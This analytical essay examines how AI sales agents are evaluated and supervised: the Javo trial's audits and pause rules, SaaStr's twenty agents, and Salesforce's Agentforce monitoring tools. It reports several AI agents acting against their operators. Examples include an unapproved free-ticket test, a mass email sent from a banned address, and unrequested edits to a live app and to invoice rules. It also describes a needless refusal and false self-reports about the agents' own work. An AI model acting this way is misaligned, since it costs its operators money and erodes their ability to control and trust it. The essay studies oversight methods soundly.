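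The retailer's chatbot would have narrowly failed a test as strict as Javo's, even though its estimated effect on returns was close to zero. Its buyers returned a 2% larger share of their orders, which Fang and colleagues correctly describe as no evidence of harm. But only 3,076 people in that comparison bought anything, so the interval is wide, from about -9% to +13%. Javo's limit of 0.5 percentage points, on a base of 4.1%, allows a relative rise of 12%.

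Fang and colleagues followed returns for a year, but the Javo trial could have followed its last buyers for at most 20 days, because customers could order until 30 September and the preprint is dated 20 October. Many refund windows are longer, and people can cancel a winter hotel booking months after making it. The short follow-up affects all groups alike, so it probably distorts the comparison between them less than it distorts the rates themselves.

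Human auditors counted the unsupported claims by reading conversations. They looked for any statement about a product, price, delivery time or policy that the site's data did not support on that day, such as a promise to deliver a sofa in three days when the product feed listed four to six weeks. Auditors need the product feed as it stood during the conversation to judge this, which is another reason to store what the agent retrieved.

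A rate per message understates how many customers receive an unsupported claim. The median Javo conversation had eight messages. If the agent wrote half of them, the 2,000 audited conversations contained about 8,000 agent messages and about 12 unsupported claims. At that rate, about 2,700 of Javo's 452,000 chatters received one. At the 1.0% limit, about 18,000 would have. GPT-5.2 made about 34 such claims in its 2,000 conversations, so Javo's advantage is too large to be chance.

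The other audit results are based on far fewer cases. By the same arithmetic, Javo used pressure tactics about once and GPT-5.2 about three times. Javo made no unauthorised offers and GPT-5.2 made three. Even if both agents were equally likely to make such offers, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three came from GPT-5.2. The auditors also labelled missed requests for a human, evasive answers to "are you a bot?" and further selling after a clear refusal, but the results don't include rates for these.

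### Checks before and during the trial

Logging errors can spoil an experiment like this before any agent talks to a visitor. Tannenbaum checked for them with an A/A test, which splits visitors into groups and treats every group the same, so any difference between the groups must come from chance or from faulty assignment or recording. Of the 100 sites, 98 passed. At the usual 5% threshold, about five would fail by chance, so two failures are no cause for concern.

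During the trial, a second check compared the number of visitors in each group with the planned split. It flagged a site if a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The check found two sites where the cookie consent banner, not the agents, was causing a problem by sending duplicate events. The faulty counts could have made either agent look better or worse, and reading the conversations would not have revealed the error. The analysis excluded the affected sessions.

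According to the preprint, the team analysed only guardrail metrics before the trial ended, so a good week of sales could not influence a decision to pause. The team tested these metrics weekly on every site. An ordinary test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing is wrong, so over 22 weeks of fresh data, the chance of at least one false alarm on a site rises to 68% (1 - 0.95^22). The trial therefore used sequential tests, which require stronger evidence at each check to keep the total risk of a false alarm fixed, however many checks there are.

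Auditors also read 5,000 conversations drawn at random within each site and month: 2,000 from Javo, 2,000 from GPT-5.2 and 1,000 from human staff. They were not told which group a conversation came from, although an AI that introduces itself is easy to tell from a person. In addition, they read every conversation that automated monitors flagged or that led to a complaint.

Any of three findings would pause an agent on a site:

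- unauthorised offers in more than 0.1% of a week's conversations;
- a complaint rate above three times the site's level before the trial;
- a single incident that a reviewer judged to risk serious harm to consumers.

An unauthorised discount offer caused pauses on two sites, totalling five of about 15,300 site-days (one site-day is one site for one day). Visitors who arrived during a pause still counted in their assigned group, which stops a vendor from improving its results by dropping the bad days.

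Tannenbaum does not state which agent made the offers, how many customers received them, or what changed before the agent resumed. The preprint's accompanying list of sites has a column for days paused but none for the agent or the cause. Most importantly, Tannenbaum gives no figure for the time between the first bad offer and the pause, since the five site-days cover only the repair. With weekly checks, the delay before the pause could be up to a week even if the monitor recognises the offer at the first check.

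### What a clean audit can show

Javo's auditors found no unauthorised offers in 2,000 conversations, but this does not mean that Javo made none in 452,000. Suppose a share p of all conversations contains a bad offer. A conversation picked at random is clean with probability 1 - p, and n random conversations are all clean with probability (1 - p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean audit would happen only 5% of the time:

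(1 - p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 2,000 this gives 0.15%, or up to roughly 680 of Javo's conversations. Dividing three by n gives almost the same answer and is easier to remember. The table shows how slowly the bound falls:

| Random conversations read, all clean | Upper bound on the fault rate | Possible cases among 452,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 13,300 |
| 500 | 0.60% | 2,700 |
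| 2,000 | 0.15% | 680 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 450 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 135 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 45 |

The trial's limit for pausing an agent was 0.1%. Even an audit that finds no problems in 2,000 conversations cannot show that Javo stayed below this limit over the five months, because showing this would take about 3,000 clean conversations. At three minutes per conversation, reading 3,000 takes 150 hours and reading 30,000 takes 1,500 hours.

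The formula assumes a simple random sample. The auditors sampled within each site and month, which gives much the same bound if busier sites contributed more conversations. If every site contributed 20, the result describes the average site, and a fault confined to a few busy sites could affect many more than 680 customers. The 452,000 figure counts people who chatted, so it equals the number of conversations only if each person chatted once. The bound also assumes that the auditors recognise every bad offer they read. If they catch four out of five, it rises to 0.19%, or about 850 conversations.

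Sales faults also tend to cluster. Suppose an outdated price file on one site makes Javo quote a wrong discount in a tenth of its conversations for a week. That would affect about 20 of the 4,500 customers who chat with Javo on an average site during the trial. An auditor who reads 20 of those 4,500 conversations has about an 8% chance of seeing any of the wrong quotes. The audit is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how often Javo makes unsupported claims across all sites, but a poor way to detect a fault on one site.

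### Why the pauses had to come from other signals

The 2,000 audited conversations were spread over 100 sites and 22 weeks, or about one Javo conversation per site per week. That is too few to support a weekly decision about a site, so the pauses must have come from automated flags and customer complaints. These direct reviewers to suspicious conversations but miss those that trigger neither.

The 0.1% limit is also too fine for the number of conversations on most sites. Javo had about 200 conversations a week on an average site, so a single bad offer puts the rate at 0.5%. A site needs at least 1,000 conversations a week to have one bad offer without exceeding the limit. On most sites, the rule therefore means pausing the agent at the first confirmed bad offer. That is sensible, but the rule would be clearer if firms wrote it that way.

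It conflicts with the sequential tests. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, a site with 200 conversations a week would still see at least one bad offer in 18% of weeks, so a statistical test could not confirm a breach from one case. That caution is useful for complaints. An average site's Javo group had about 2,500 visitors a week and, at the rate seen without an agent, would produce one complaint every two weeks. Two complaints in the same week exceed three times that rate, but this would happen by chance in about 9% of weeks, or some 200 times over the whole trial. A firm can reasonably wait for more evidence before it acts on complaints, but it should act on the first forbidden discount.

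The three unauthorised offers by GPT-5.2 raise doubts about how many such offers the monitors caught. If they come from the random sample of 2,000, the estimated rate is 0.15%, or about 690 such offers in its 459,500 conversations (95% interval roughly 140 to 2,000). Unless nearly all of them were made on a handful of sites, even 140 offers should have triggered far more pauses than the trial had, so the monitors would have missed most of them.

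The three offers may also have come from conversations that the monitors had flagged. There would then be no conflict, but the count could not be turned into a rate, and the comparison with Javo's zero would depend on how well the monitors recognise each agent's mistakes. Tannenbaum does not separate randomly sampled conversations from flagged ones. A firm running its own audit should always do so, because it can find the mistakes its monitors miss only in the random sample.

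Either way, the offers got through even though GPT-5.2 had instructions to offer nothing outside the list and filters checked for invented discounts. As with BMW Toronto's offer, if ordinary software inserted the approved terms, there would be little need to search for bad offers afterwards.

### A version that sold better and followed rules worse

The company also tested a version of Javo trained without what the preprint calls constraint data, the part of the training material meant to keep the agent within its rules. This version took part only in tests with simulated customers. Tannenbaum reports its score on SalesLLM and on τ-bench, where an agent has to serve simulated shop customers while following the shop's written policy:

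| Model | Selling: SalesLLM (0 to 10) | Following policy: τ-bench retail (tasks passed) |
|---|---|---|
| Javo's base model, before sales training | 5.73 | 65% |
| Javo | 7.01 | 73% |
| Javo without constraint data | 7.13 | 58% |
| Best frontier model | 6.21 | 73% |

A manager choosing by sales score would have picked the version without constraint data. Its lead of 0.12 is within the margin of error for Javo's score (6.87 to 7.15), though it also did slightly better on two other sales measures. It failed 42% of τ-bench tasks, compared with 27% for Javo, and did worse than the base model on that benchmark. Training on sales conversations alone seems to have made the model better at selling but less reliable. In a live shop, revenue would have looked the same or slightly better, and the damage would have appeared later in returns, complaints and audits.

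A high sales score from simulated customers can mean that the customers were unrealistic. In *SmartSalesBench*, Teja, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran 13,680 simulated phone sales with buyers designed to resist. In their baseline experiment, 24% of conversations generated with one small language model ended in a purchase, compared with 73% of those generated with another. They rejected the model with the highest sales because its buyers gave in too easily.

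Real sales figures can also be too noisy to expose a bad change. The retailer that Fang and colleagues studied let a language model rewrite the titles of products it advertised on Google. Sales from those products fell by 4.6%, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 1.2 million products. Views of the adverts fell by 7.7% and clicks by 10.3%, and both drops were clearly significant. The model had dropped popular phrases such as "New Arrival" from the titles. A manager tracking views and clicks could have acted within days, even though the sales figures alone gave no firm reason to intervene.

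Limiting a new system's reach makes its effects harder to detect. When the same retailer introduced AI-written push messages, it sent them to only about 40% of the customers in the treatment group. Sales across the whole group rose by 1.6%, but even with 13.7 million people, this was indistinguishable from zero. If the customers who received the messages were typical, the effect on them was about 4%. This limit protected most customers from possible mistakes but weakened the measurement. A staged release, in which a firm gives a changed agent more traffic in steps that depend on the results so far, limits exposure in a similar way, so the firm needs metrics that respond faster than revenue.

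### How much weight the trial can bear

Tannenbaum is founder and chief executive of AISO Boost, the company that operates Javo, and many of the 100 sites came through its network of clients and agencies. The preprint discloses this and does not claim independent statistical review, study registration or outside ethics approval. Its argument relies on limits and expected ranges that Tannenbaum says he fixed in advance, but nobody else can confirm this without a dated public plan. One appendix nevertheless lists deviations from a "Registered Plan".

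At least one of the preset numbers seems to have changed. Under the plan, Javo counts as no worse than human staff if its conversion is at most 10% lower, but the results use a limit of 7%. Javo passes under either limit, since the lower end of the interval is -5.0%, but the discrepancy weakens the claim that the author settled the criteria beforehand.

One benchmark criterion described as set in advance raises a similar question because it uses SmartSalesBench, which Teja and colleagues posted on 9 October, after the trial had ended. They had not yet released its code, though they intended to. The author may have had early access. The main result also contains a smaller error. The revenue comparison covers 85 sites, but its stated sample of 8.2 million is the number of visitors in the two groups across all 100.

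Some of the reporting counts in the trial's favour. The preprint includes the duplicated consent events, the pauses and the failure to beat human staff, which a company seeking only good publicity could have left out. I would rely least on the lead over GPT-5.2 in revenue per visitor, because it doesn't fit the other figures.

The lower rate of unsupported claims is more believable because it comes from a sizeable count by auditors who did not know which agent's output they were reading.

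Fang and colleagues also had ties to the firm they studied. Two of the five authors were consultants to the retailer during the project, a third was its employee, and the other two declared no conflicts. They analysed individual purchase data for five of the retailer's seven AI projects and reported the failed advertising titles along with the successes. But the retailer gave them no chat transcripts, citing confidentiality and customers' privacy. They could therefore measure what the chatbot sold and how many orders customers returned, but could not check whether it had promised anything false.

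## SaaStr's twenty agents and the work of checking them

SaaStr runs conferences for founders of business-software companies and publishes advice for them. Two of its salespeople quit in May 2025, and the company replaced them with AI agents. A year later, about three people and twenty agents handled its sales, marketing, event planning and invoicing. SaaStr's posts describe individual failures in much more detail than the Javo trial does, including what the agent wrote when someone asked about the mistake, but SaaStr has not run a controlled comparison like that trial.

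### The deployment and who describes it

According to SaaStr, its number of agents peaked near 30 and then fell to about 20, because agents with overlapping jobs gave conflicting answers to the same question. SaaStr bought some of the agents, which write to prospects or answer website visitors, and built others on Replit, a service that lets people create software by describing it to a model. The agent with the widest duties, 10K, began in January 2026 as a dashboard of sales figures. It now runs a newsletter to about 450,000 people, prepares advertising campaigns and turns signed contracts into invoices.

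The largest figures come from an inbound agent that runs on Qualified, which Salesforce now owns. For one event cycle, SaaStr reports 2.25 million website sessions, about 402,000 interactions and 614 meetings, with an average deal size of around $85,000. SaaStr's *We Booked 614 Meetings With One Inbound Agent* also reports "almost zero complaints" about booking this way.

Many of the 402,000 interactions may not have been conversations. SaaStr's *AI Inbound*, which gives earlier figures for the same agent, lists 45,188 sessions in which the agent engaged with a visitor, but only 1,025 conversations and 91 meetings. If the ratios stayed the same, the 402,000 interactions included only about 7,000 to 9,000 conversations. At three minutes each, an auditor would need 450 hours to read 9,000 conversations and about 20,000 hours to read 402,000.

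SaaStr has an interest in making this way of working look good because it sells sponsorships to AI vendors. SaaStr's *The Agents Episode #006* (2026), a tour of its agents, ends by inviting such companies to sponsor its podcast. HappyFox, whose software is among the tools SaaStr lists, also sponsors the podcast. Salesforce uses the 614 meetings in its own marketing. The failures are more believable than the successes because they embarrass SaaStr and its vendors, although frank accounts of failure also attract an audience. The posts can include only the failures that somebody noticed.

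### Free tickets, a past event and a broken workflow

In one week, evidently in December 2025, SaaStr had four incidents with its agents. The least serious was a workspace that would not load.

The most expensive incident began when an outbound agent started an A/B test without approval, sending two versions of a message to see which did better. One version offered free tickets to SaaStr's main conference, and the offer cost the company more than $2,000 within minutes. SaaStr noticed "fairly quickly" but does not explain how, and the vendor did not notice. If the test had kept running, that version would probably have won. SaaStr lacked a record linking each version of the message to an offer that a person had approved. With that record, software could have blocked the free tickets before the message went out.

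Another agent invited people to a London event that had already taken place. SaaStr does not explain how it noticed this mistake either. It blames language models' weak sense of time, but the agent may also have copied the invitation from an outdated page. In a later post about sales agents, SaaStr says its agents sometimes took old event dates from the internet and put them in emails. Staff found these errors by reading the output. To tell the two causes apart, an investigator needs to know which date the software gave the model and what text the agent retrieved. Whatever the cause, ordinary software can compare every event date in an outgoing message with today's date.

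The third failure came from a vendor, which released a "hot fix" that removed the prompt structure behind one of SaaStr's workflows. The workflow stopped, so the problem was obvious, but SaaStr had received no warning and had to rebuild. A configuration version that covered the vendor's side would have shown what changed and perhaps let SaaStr stay on the old version for a while.

A failure that doesn't stop the agent can last much longer. SaaStr describes an agent that stopped taking in new data because of a bug but kept producing output and raised no error or alert. Staff investigated only when the results seemed slightly off. An alarm on the age of the newest data would have caught this. Tunguz, an investor who runs his own agent, saw an error rate of zero for six weeks, then 15%, then 34%. The rate rose because he had repaired software that was hiding failures, including 21 stalled threads,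 the oldest stuck for 18 days. A firm that improves its monitoring should expect its reported error rate to rise at first.

SaaStr writes that the vendors fixed the free-ticket and date faults, adding "we think" in both cases. It could check the fixes by sending test campaigns to its own staff, and repeating them whenever a vendor changes its product.

### An email to 1,000 people from a prohibited address

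In May 2026, five minutes before going on stage at their conference, SaaStr's founder Jason Lemkin and its chief AI officer Amelia Lerutte wanted to invite founders and investors to a brunch. The agent that runs the event website refused. It reported finding only 17 suitable people and asked for a spreadsheet, even though it had access to the full attendee data. They turned to 10K, which searched 10,000 records, removed a software company it had mistaken for an investor, sent a sample and asked for approval. It then emailed more than 1,000 people from an address whose use SaaStr had banned for years.

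The ban was in 10K's stored rules. When asked about the mistake, 10K replied that it had forgotten to read the rules and that it should have sent an irreversible action like this to another model for review.

10K had asked for approval before sending the email, but SaaStr does not say whether the approver saw the sending address or how anyone spotted the mistake. The approval record should have included the sender, the recipients and the text. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping a separate log of what an agent reads from memory. Such a log would show whether 10K had really skipped the rules or had read them and used the address anyway.

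*The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a similar case with a coding agent. During a live show, with users waiting, the agent ignored its rules and manually changed a database entry. This removed the only chance to check whether its code fix worked. The agent later wrote that it had perceived urgency. Both accounts rely on an agent's explanation of its own behaviour, so time pressure may not be the real cause. They are better evidence that an agent can break a rule in its instructions.

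SaaStr concludes that irreversible actions need a hard stop that does not depend on the agent's memory. Blocking one address takes little code, but the block has to cover every way of sending email. 10K sent this message through a bulk-email interface it had never used before, so a check in SaaStr's usual newsletter tool might have missed it. SaaStr has found the same weakness elsewhere in its software, which had five copies of one suppression rule. When correcting a rule, its agents tended to change only the copy someone had pointed out.

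### Changes that nobody asked for

The next two failures changed SaaStr's own software. Lemkin had connected Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to his Google Drive and forgotten about it. Claude also had access to SaaStr's apps on Replit. It found a document of loose ideas for SaaStr Connect, a product that matches chief executives with sales leaders they might hire. It treated the ideas as instructions and changed the scoring formula in the live app. (The formula scored matches between people and employers, not sales leads.)

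Lemkin found out by chance, when a build message on Replit mentioned a conflict with the document's name. He asked Claude if there was any record of the session, and Claude said there was none. Replit probably still had the changed code, since SaaStr counts the saved code changes for its other agents. But a code history only shows what changed, and SaaStr needed a trace linking the document Claude had read to the edit that followed, with a field for who had authorised the edit. Lemkin disconnected both services.

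In the same week, SaaStr lost track of a signed deal. 10K normally marks a signed contract as won in the customer database and sends the invoice. While SaaStr was moving its marketing data to a new system, Anthropic's Fable model added a rule to skip contracts that might be non-disclosure or non-binding agreements. SaaStr signs only sales contracts in that system. The rule skipped a real sale because the contract's title did not include the event's name, although its listed items did. Lemkin noticed because the usual email about a closed deal never arrived.

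There was no record of the rule change, its author or its reason, and no entry for each contract the rule skipped. Even without those records, a simpler automated check that compared signed contracts with invoices every night would have found the gap within a day, whatever the cause.

SaaStr calls this kind of failure "model aggression", meaning the model does more than anyone asked because the extra step seems correct. It says this is harder to detect than a gradual decline in quality, because each change looks reasonable when someone finally finds it. That seems right, and it limits how much staff can catch by looking for odd output.

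SaaStr also admits that it learns about its agents' decisions by accident. In its example, 10K reported that it was dropping Reve, an image tool, but SaaStr learned about the end of its Notion subscription from an email that Notion sent to inactive users. SaaStr's posts conflict on who ended the subscription. In one, 10K "killed" it, while in Lemkin's account, Lerutte read Notion's email and decided to cancel. A proper record would let SaaStr establish whether a person or an agent ended the seven-year contract.

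### Why an agent's account of its work is not a log

SaaStr says that an agent's reports on its own work were wrong four times during one 11-hour day of building software. Checking each fix took longer than building it. SaaStr does not list the errors or say how many reports were correct, so readers cannot calculate an error rate.

A language model writes a report on its work the same way it writes a sales email. The report may be accurate if the software gives the model the results of its tool calls, but the model can still write a fluent report without them. Ordinary software writes a log entry when the action happens, and questioning the model later does not change that entry.

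In April 2026, an agent that ranked conference sessions dropped Lerutte's own session from its top ten. When SaaStr asked why, the agent attributed the omission to the connection to the event database and suggested that staff had told it to filter sessions by title. SaaStr says neither was true. SaaStr's *Top 10 Takeaways from The Agents #002* adds that Lerutte then asked the agent to check its records, and it replied, "I don't have a clear audit trail showing which specific change removed it."

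SaaStr says the agent was lazy and stopped after 50 sessions. A programming error is at least as likely. Many databases return long lists in pages, and code that fetches only the first page works until the list is longer than one page. SaaStr had just added about 20 speakers. A log of how many sessions the agent received and how many existed would have revealed the shortfall, and the code would show why.

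SaaStr was more willing to believe its agents when they admitted fault. It accepted 10K's answer that it had forgotten to read its rules and Claude's answer that no record existed. People's admissions are credible partly because people face consequences for making them, which a model does not. A model may also simply agree with a user who insists that it was wrong, so its admissions need the same checking as its excuses.

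SaaStr recommends an independent referee that scores the output after every change. This can work if the referee reads the actual database or the sent emails instead of the agent's summary. For sensitive workflows, SaaStr also requires staff to ask the agent what it plans to do before it acts. The answer is another self-report, so it helps only if someone compares the plan with what the agent then does, or if software blocks any action outside the plan.

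### Three supervised deals

SaaStr applied this rule to 10K's finance work. Staff supervised the workflow for three deals and let it run by itself on the fourth. The workflow has produced one incorrect invoice since then. SaaStr says supervising the first three deals reduced the error rate.

Three deals are too few to support that. Even if all three were clean, the formula used for Javo's audits gives a 95% upper bound of about 63% on the error rate. A workflow that got one invoice in five wrong would pass three checks about half the time. Ten clean deals would lower the bound to 26%, and it would take 59 to reach 5%.

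The one incorrect invoice does not give an error rate either, because SaaStr does not say how many deals the workflow has handled. One error in 20 deals would be worrying, but one in 500 might be better than a person would do. The count also seems to leave out the deal that the added rule skipped, since that failure of the same workflow produced no invoice.

Some billing errors may also remain hidden, because customers who pay too little have no reason to complain and those who pay too much may not notice. When SaaStr connected 10K to its accounts, the agent found two customers still paying $300 a month each for a product that the company had stopped supporting six years earlier. People made that mistake long before 10K existed, but neither customer had complained about the charges, which totaled about $43,000. SaaStr therefore cannot rely on complaints to count wrong invoices.

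In a post published after the conference, SaaStr (2026) argues that recoverable mistakes need less control than permanent ones. A wrong invoice can be corrected, but money wired to the wrong account may be lost. This is a better reason to release the workflow early than three clean deals are, but it assumes that someone finds the wrong invoice.

SaaStr checked its sales emails much more thoroughly. Staff reviewed the first 1,000 from one agent by hand and changed the agent 47 times to make it less aggressive on pricing. Contracts arrive too slowly for this kind of review. SaaStr has about 150 sponsors, so at one contract per sponsor a year, supervising 59 deals would take almost five months.

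A better staged release could begin with old contracts. 10K would draft invoices for last year's 150 deals without sending them, and software would compare the drafts with the correct invoices. If all 150 matched, the upper bound on the error rate would fall to 2% for contracts like those. On new deals, the agent could then prepare each invoice for a person to send. Later it could send standard invoices below a set amount by itself, while a person still approved large or unusual ones. SaaStr would need to decide beforehand how many correct invoices justify the next step and which errors would return the agent to an earlier one. It would also need to count every signed contract, including those for which the agent did nothing.

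Firms should rerun the test on old contracts whenever the model or the rules change. The three supervised deals could not have tested a rule that Fable added later. If any of last year's contracts lacked the event's name in the title, a rerun would have revealed the fault before it affected a new customer.

### From half an hour a day to sixteen

The time SaaStr spent supervising its agents grew much faster than the number of agents. The first and last rows below come from Lemkin, the February figure from SaaStr's *From 1 Agent to 20+* (2026), and the March estimate from SaaStr's *The Top 5 Issues Managing Multiple AI Agents in Production* (2026).

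| Date | Agents | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 3 | 30 minutes a day, two people combined |
| February 2026 | More than 20 | 15 to 20 hours a week for each of two people |
| March 2026 | 20 | 6.7 hours a day needed, 3 to 4 available |
| Mid-2026 | More than 20 | 8 hours a day for each of two people |

Between the first and last rows, the number of agents rose about sevenfold, while the time spent on them each day rose 32-fold, from half an hour to 16 hours. Time per agent went from ten minutes a day to almost 50. Lemkin's explanation is that the early agents carried out set tasks and failed visibly, so staff only had to check the task, whereas the newer ones make decisions and propose their own work, so someone has to judge each decision.

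His description of Lerutte's Tuesday suggests that much of this time goes into new projects. She spent about one hour on revenue figures, campaign results, overdue payments and checks that automations were running. She started the other seven with a small job, redirecting some web forms to Salesforce. The agent commented that the page around one form was poor, and by the end of the day they had rebuilt the sponsor page and added a personalised brochure that tracks what each sponsor reads. On another day, Lemkin spent 13 hours on verification and optimisation and built no new features.

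According to another SaaStr post, agent management takes 30% of Lerutte's time, or about two and a half hours of a working day. The eight hours are therefore a poor estimate of the time needed to supervise twenty agents, but they do show that the agents have not freed these two people from daily work. A firm that wants to know whether an agent saves labour should record time spent checking separately from time spent building.

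SaaStr advises reading every output of a new sales agent for the first 30 days. After ten months, SaaStr itself was skimming output daily, sometimes for only ten minutes, and spot-checking conversations and emails. This routine catches visible mistakes such as a wrong date, but it cannot find a contract that the agent skipped without reporting it. It also gives no error rate, because the sample is not random.

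Simple counts can catch some problems that skimming conversations misses. The inbound agent assigns meetings to salespeople according to the kinds of deals each has closed before, and for a while it sent too many established companies to one person. A different SaaStr bot flagged that one staff member had been out of the rotation for two months. A weekly count of meetings per person would have revealed the problem much sooner, without anyone having to read a conversation.

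### When extra rules broke an agent

People often respond to a mistake by adding a rule, and SaaStr's free pitch-deck grader shows where this can lead. The grader, which scores the presentations that founders show to investors, is not a sales agent, but staff maintained it in much the same way. Whenever it misread a deck, often by mistaking a revenue forecast for current revenue, Lemkin added another exception to the prompt.

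By the fourteenth, the model returned "no data" for almost any deck that contained both a current figure and a forecast, as nearly all do. The software stored "no data" as zero, which pulled every part of the score down to zero, and the founder received an F. Of the last 305 submissions, 88 did not complete, and 53% of the 216 that did got an F. Lemkin saw the grades but assumed that people were uploading bad decks. SaaStr eventually threw out almost all the rules and started again.

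SaaStr concludes that too many guardrails are as dangerous as too few, but its fourteen guardrails were instructions in a prompt, and the model had to weigh all of them each time it read a deck. A rule outside the model, such as a block on a banned email address, does not make the model more cautious about anything else. Such a rule can still stop legitimate work, as the contract rule did, but a firm can test it separately and log every case it blocks. The software also contained an ordinary bug that stored a missing value as zero, turning the model's caution into a false grade.

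SaaStr could have kept a set of old decks with known correct grades and regraded them after each new exception. That would have shown which exception caused the collapse. A firm also needs to read a sample of the sales or invoices its rules block, because a rise in blocked cases can come from worse customers or a worse rule.

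## Salesforce's monitoring tools and what customers did with them

SaaStr's staff found many of their agents' faults by accident or by skimming output. In November 2025 Salesforce, which sells customer databases to sales teams, launched tools meant to make finding such faults systematic. The tools are part of Agentforce, its platform for building agents, which SaaStr also uses to write to prospects. Salesforce documents in detail what the tools record. There is much less detail about what anyone changed as a result, and most of it comes from Salesforce or from customers quoted at the launch.

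### What a session record contains

A session is an exchange between a user and an agent. According to Salesforce's *Investigate Agent Sessions and Intents*, a lesson for administrators, the session page shows the transcript beside the trace. The trace lists each step with its duration and status, including which subagent took the request, what the agent retrieved, which actions it ran and when it wrote the reply. A subagent handles one kind of task, such as cancellations. In the stored data, Salesforce's *AI Agent Interaction Step DMO* links every step to the previous step, the session, the customer and a span. A newer table of warnings and errors, described in Salesforce's *Ai Agent Session Log DMO*, can link an error to the earlier one that caused it, even in another agent.

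These records would reproduce most of the constructed BMW trace. The lesson does not list human approval among the steps, so a firm should check whether it has to add that itself.

The session table also leaves out sessions created by email in real time, which is a bigger problem for sales than for support. The sales agent's emails appear on an activity timeline, according to Salesforce's *Agentforce for Sales Development Implementation Guide*, so a salesperson can read what the agent sent but may have to look elsewhere for the steps that led to it.

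### How the tools score and group conversations

Salesforce first tried scoring whole sessions, but an agent could answer one question well and the next badly. Scoring single answers also failed, because a reply often makes little sense without the messages before it. As Salesforce's *How Do You Know if Your AI Agent Is Doing a Good Job?* explains, the team settled on "moments", stretches of conversation in which the agent deals with one request. An automated reviewer (a language model that reads the records and labels faults) scores each moment from 1 to 5 and writes a short reason.

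Salesforce's *Monitor Agent Metrics and Scores* defines the main measures. The last column applies them to the furniture agent's bulk discount on an order of only 40 chairs.

| Measure | What it counts | The wrong discount |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Interactions with actions that finished without errors | Success |
| Deflection rate | Sessions that ended without a handover | Success |
| Quality score | Relevance of the response to the request | Probably high: the customer asked for a discount and got one |
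| Context relevance | Whether the agent retrieved the right source | High: it used the right price list |
| Answer faithfulness | How closely the response follows the source | Low, if the reviewer notices the 50-chair rule |

Only the last measure is likely to flag the mistake, and Agentforce calculates it only if the firm has switched on two features. A perfect faithfulness score means only that the answer matches its source. If a BMW employee had entered the loan balance as the approved offer, Quinn's text would have matched the source and still been wrong.

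A separate process groups similar requests. According to Salesforce's *Gain Complete Visibility Into Your AI Agents With Agentforce Optimization*, it creates new groups weekly from a sample of at least 30 days or 50,000 moments, and each group needs at least ten moments. Because the process groups requests by what customers wanted, not by what the agent did, right and wrong answers about bulk discounts end up in the same group, and a manager still has to compare them.

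The software also takes four to five hours after a session closes to work out what the customer wanted, and it labels new topics only in a weekly run. The trace is available immediately, but someone has to know which session to open.

### Linking sessions to sales, and keeping them

Salesforce's *AI Agent Session DMO* links a session to the chat or phone call it came from, and the *AI Agent Session Participant DMO* links each participant to a person's record. From there a firm can look up that person's meetings and orders. The firm can then see that a customer bought something after talking to the agent, but not whether the conversation caused the sale or whether the invoice matched the offer. To check the invoice against the offer, the firm needs the same offer number in the conversation and the order.

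Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes how to copy a full trace to another system in OpenTelemetry's format. Each request exports one session, which must have started in the previous 72 hours. This 72-hour limit doesn't apply to storage in Data 360, Salesforce's data platform. The page gives no retention period for that storage, so a firm should get one in writing.

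A firm that wants its own copies cannot wait for complaints before exporting sessions. If the furniture sale had been a single session starting on Monday morning, the firm would have been unable to export it by Thursday afternoon, perhaps before the customer had accepted. The firm would have to export open sessions every day, each time replacing the previous day's copy.

### One fault, from a low score to a retest

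Salesforce has described several repairs to its own agents, but no account covers every step from the first bad conversation to a comparison of the old and new versions. The most complete account is about the agent on its Help site, which answers support questions and does not sell. Twice a month, a team tests how agents perform in hypothetical situations. In one test, the Help agent scored 59% for answer quality, against a baseline of 60%. Staff investigated and found that it was making up web addresses. They shipped a fix and repeated the test, and the agent scored 67%.

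A one-point drop could easily be chance unless the test had many thousands of questions, so the score alone was little evidence of a fault. The drop did prompt people to look, and they found the problem. The eight-point rise is more convincing, but Salesforce does not give the number of questions. If the score is the share of good answers, each test would have needed about 280 questions to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. The share of made-up addresses would have been a better check on the fix than general answer quality. Ordinary software can measure this by requesting every address, even before the customer sees the answer.

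The best-documented change to the sales agent was in how it writes emails. According to Salesforce's *100 Million Missed Opportunities Later, We Found a Better Way To Sell*, the standard prompts produced emails that were too generic for most prospects, so staff wrote more detailed prompts that draw on product guides. The table compares both fixes with the example of a fictional holiday resort in Salesforce's lesson.

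| Step | Help agent | Sales agent | Invented resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Test score of 59% | Emails too generic | 67% of cancellation sessions handed to another agent or a person |
| Diagnosis | Made-up web addresses | Prompts ignored the prospect's interest | Incomplete, overlapping help articles |
| Change | A fix, not described | Detailed prompts, product guides | One full article, new instructions |
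| Test before release | Not described | Not described | Yes, results not given |
| Limited release | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| Comparison | 67% after release | A/B tests continuing, no results | Handovers down to 28% after three weeks |

Even the invented example does not include a limited release. The manager in it checks the repair by reading 15 recent sessions. All 15 are good, but the share of bad sessions could still be as high as 18% (the 95% upper bound).

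Salesforce could fill the sales agent's gaps with data it already has. It could take 200 saved enquiries, have the agent answer each one using the old prompts and then the new ones, and ask salespeople to choose the better email without knowing which prompts produced it. Someone would also check each product claim against the guides. The agent would then use the new prompts with a small random share of leads, while staff tracked complaints, opt-outs and false claims.

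Comparing sales results takes longer. Between July and 1 October the agent contacted 68,000 leads, who sent 2,400 replies and booked 800 meetings. If each reply came from a different lead, a test would need about 23,500 leads, split evenly between the two versions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth rise in replies. Detecting a one-fifth rise in meetings with the same probability would take about 72,000 leads, more than the agent contacted in the whole period.

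In its early months, the sales agent answered "I don't know" to 30% of questions about a lead. Salesforce says that cleaner data and repeated training cut this to under 10%. The share would also fall if the agent guessed more often, so the drop is weak evidence of improvement without the share of answers that were correct.

The second repair was to the software around the agents. In *How Agentforce Lead Nurturing Agents Generated $100M+ Pipeline Under Rate-Limited Infrastructure*, Mhatre, a Salesforce engineering director, reports that early versions failed 50% to 60% of the time because of overloaded systems and duplicate approaches to the same lead. He says his team added a queue that ensures the system engages each lead only once and handles replies before new emails and reminders. He gives no failure rate for the new system. Counting the leads who received two first emails is enough to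 find duplicates, without reading any conversations.

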